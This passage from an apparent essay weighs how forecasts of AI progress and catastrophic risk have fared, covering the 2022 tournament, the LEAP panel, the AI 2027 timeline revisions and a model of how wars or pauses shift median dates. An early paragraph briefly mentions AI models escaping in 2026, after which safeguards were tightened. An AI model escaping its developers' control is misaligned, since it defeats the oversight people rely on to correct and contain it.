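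Optimists can also argue that people learn from close calls. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and the world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. This argument is better than pointing to survival alone, because it includes a reason for the risk to have fallen. But 12,000 warheads are still enough for the largest war that Xia and colleagues modeled, and more countries have nuclear weapons now than in 1962.

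The escapes by AI models in 2026 can be read in the same two ways. They did not lead to a catastrophe, and OpenAI tightened its safeguards afterwards. But lessons from one escape may not prevent the next, because each new AI model can do things the last one could not, whereas nuclear warheads work much as they did in 1962.

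## How forecasts of AI have scored

Many forecasts of AI progress can now be checked against what happened. Superforecasters, who usually do well by relying on base rates, badly underestimated AI progress. People who extrapolated recent trends often did better, though some expected faster progress than occurred.

### The 2022 tournament

The largest test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some of the 169 participants were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and the others were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events up to about two years ahead. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

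By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
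| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts gave each outcome at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so they amount to little more than one observation, which favors the experts' view of AI by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If the results were independent, they would favor it by about 65 to 1.

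Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups expected too much of climate technology, the experts more so. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 metric tons that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and the experts 600,000. Experts may expect more of their own field than outsiders do, which makes their forecasts more accurate when the field advances quickly and less accurate when it doesn't.

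An earlier experiment had a similar result. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI performance on several benchmarks. The forecasters expected the best model to solve about 13% of the problems in the MATH benchmark a year later, but it solved 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that by the second year machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters still underestimated progress.

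### Extrapolation against judgment

The institute also compared the tournament's forecasters with two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either one. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the formula that extended the trend.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Both formulas are outside views, but for AI one predicts no further progress and the other predicts more, so a forecaster who decides to trust the past still has to choose between them.

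Forecasts that AI progress would soon slow have often been wrong. In February 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that the length of tasks AI can complete was following an S-curve and would soon level off. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic released models on the same day that stayed on the exponential trend. These two models showed that the plateau had not begun, though it could still come later.

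Extrapolation can overshoot too, as it did with Kurzweil's forecast of computing prices. In his widely read 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner extended trends in compute and algorithms and concluded that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. In mid-2026, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* rated three of the essay's claims as on track, one as wrong and four as too early to judge. The wrong claim was that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead, when Chinese models were only three to six months behind. The scorecard also found AI revenue well short of the essay's projected path to about $100 billion a year.

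Many published predictions don't come with probabilities, so readers can't tell whether the forecasters were overconfident. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% hit rate would be excellent if each prediction had a 30% chance of coming true and poor if each had an 80% chance.

### The expert panel

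The institute has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects probability forecasts from experts, superforecasters and members of the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), with answers from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, asked whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040.

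The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came in November 2026, about 14 months after the survey closed. If the chance had been the same every year, the experts' forecast of 60% by 2040 would imply only about a 7% chance by November 2026, and less if they expected the chance to rise over time. They seem to have been right that a solution would probably come by 2040, but to have expected it far too late.

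Forecasting itself may be another example. In a survey published in February 2026, the panel predicted when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test that uses questions about future events. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, warns in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) against taking the answers as simple enthusiasm about AI.

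By July 2026 the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters still finished ahead of the ten best AI systems, but by only 0.26 points a question, down from 20 points in the spring of 2025. The remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

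The panel's expectations have risen. In April and May 2026 it rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts gave level 8 a 35% chance and levels 9 and 10 together another 35%. Level 9 is close to the standard for transformative AI, so these experts gave transformative AI about a one in three chance of arriving by 2040. Superforecasters, who had raised their estimates more since 2025, gave levels 9 and 10 together a 31.5% chance.

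The panel's median date for AGI was 2050. Panelists were predicting when most of them will agree that AGI exists, so their answers depend on guesses about one another's future opinions as well as about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute issued a correction after readers of its *Introducing LEAP* noticed that the institute had misreported the answers to an earlier question of this kind.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

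The best-known recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and then improves extremely fast. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by a co-author on Astral Codex Ten, says that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and that his co-authors had later dates. It suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, with about a one in five chance that things would move faster.

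The project has revised its dates several times since. It has also changed the milestone it forecasts, so the rows below are not all comparable:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (Kokotajlo) | Explosive improvement of AI by AI | 2028 |
| Around the start of 2026 (Kokotajlo) | AI worth more to a company than all its human programmers | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 (Kokotajlo) | The same | Mid-2028 |
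| August 2026 (Kokotajlo) | AI worth more than all its human researchers | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 (all authors) | The same | Probably 2027 |

In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said that press coverage of the move to later dates contained substantial errors. Forecasts began to move earlier again soon afterwards, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

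An early outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that events were only about a month behind the AI 2027 scenario. But the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August 2026 the scenario's authors put it at 70% to 90%. In the scenario, China's government had merged the country's AI projects by then, which had not happened. One author wrote in a comment on Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario. Aschenbrenner's trends had led him to expect too much revenue, so forecasters who extrapolate don't all miss in the same direction.

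*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how much the dates depend on a few uncertain numbers. Its simplest model starts with how many times faster programmers work with AI, subtracts 1, and assumes that the result grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's August estimates give this calculation:

1. Programmers work twice as fast with AI, so the starting value is 1.
2. AI could replace them when the speed-up reaches 20, which is a value of 19.
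3. Getting from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19), or about 4.2 doublings.
4. At five months per doubling, that takes 21 months, until about May 2028.

Anthropic's surveys of its employees suggest a doubling time of about two months, which would bring the milestone forward to the spring of 2027. But employees may exaggerate how much AI helps them. If AI makes programmers only 4% faster, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, a doubling time of five months would delay the milestone until 2030.

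The sudden change in November followed METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. About 80% of the extra speed was due to AI, so AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times normal. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that this was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

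This is a striking miss by forecasters whom critics had accused of expecting too much. But "five months ahead" describes only one measure, AI's contribution to AI research, which in August had been far behind schedule. Part of the reversal may have occurred because that contribution is hard to measure. The forecasters' simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi gives the milestone somewhat less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027, and worries that some people are overreacting to a report that mostly confirmed what the companies had been saying.

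Other forecasters had also thought a large acceleration unlikely. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median 20.5% chance of a threefold acceleration and superforecasters 18%, even assuming that AI would outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Progress at 1.9 times the old pace is well short of threefold, so those forecasts could still prove right.

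### Shocks in published timelines

Kokotajlo and his colleagues now base their dates on AI developing as fast as is technically possible, with nothing deliberately slowing it down. Until August 2026 their documents implied that the dates allowed for deliberate delays, but they admit that they had hardly thought about the question and that some of them had assumed the dates did not. The November forecast therefore excludes the pause that they urge companies and governments to adopt.

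They don't give a date adjusted for war either. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticizes the project's overall forecasts for never mentioning a conflict over Taiwan, and another AI scenario for having China blockade the island only in 2034, in response to American cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects. Grace and colleagues' 2047 date also assumes no major disruption. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders include shocks, but they estimate the chance of meeting a deadline rather than a date that shocks would push back. LEAP's question about AGI doesn't tell panelists to assume no major disruption, so any who expected a war or a ban should have allowed for it in their forecasts.

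A simple model shows how far such an adjustment might move a forecast. Suppose transformative AI has the same chance of arriving in every year, at rate a, and something that ends its development for good happens at rate h. The chance that AI arrives within t years is:

a/(a + h) × (1 − e^(−(a + h)t))

Setting this to 50% gives the new median. The table shows how much later it is:

| Median date without a halt | Halt rate of 0.5% a year | Halt rate of 2% a year |
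|---|---|---|
| 1 year away | 1 day later | 5 days later |
| 5 years away | 1 month later | 4 months later |
| 24 years away | 2 years later | 14 years later |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures for war imply a rate of about 2% a year. Even a rate of 10% a year, roughly what the betting odds on an invasion of Taiwan imply, would add less than four weeks to a median forecast of one year. The real shifts should be smaller, because most wars would delay AI rather than end it.

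Leaving out shocks is therefore a minor flaw in a forecast for 2027 but a serious one in a forecast for 2050. However, a deliberate pause becomes more likely as AI becomes more powerful, so a constant rate probably understates the chance of a halt in the next few years. The median also doesn't show the chance that AI never arrives, which at 2% a year is 3% in the top row and 41% in the bottom row.

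### Forecasts of catastrophe

The tournament also asked about disasters before 2100. It defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. The overall figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the table adds the tournament's medians for AI:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
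| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Spread evenly over the century, a 9% to 20% risk of catastrophe is 0.6% to 1.4% in any five years. Much of the experts' figure comes from AI, and a catastrophe caused by very capable AI would come too late to delay its arrival. On these forecasts, a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is unlikely to delay AI soon. The figures exclude smaller shocks, such as a war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories but killed far fewer people.

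The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and beliefs about any of the long-run risks, so the experts' closer forecasts of AI benchmarks don't support their higher estimates of risk. Participants who worried most about AI and those who worried least had also largely agreed about the near term, so fast progress does little to show which group is right about extinction.

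There are other reasons to distrust both columns. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out before the end. The estimates may also depend on how the questions were worded. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, but nobody had tested this.

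Months of argument changed few minds. In the institute's follow-up with 22 people, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group at 0.12%. To move a skeptic from 0.12% to 20%, evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. A model winning a mathematics medal earlier than expected is far weaker evidence of danger than that, because a safe AI could win one just as early.

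The tournament's next large set of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.
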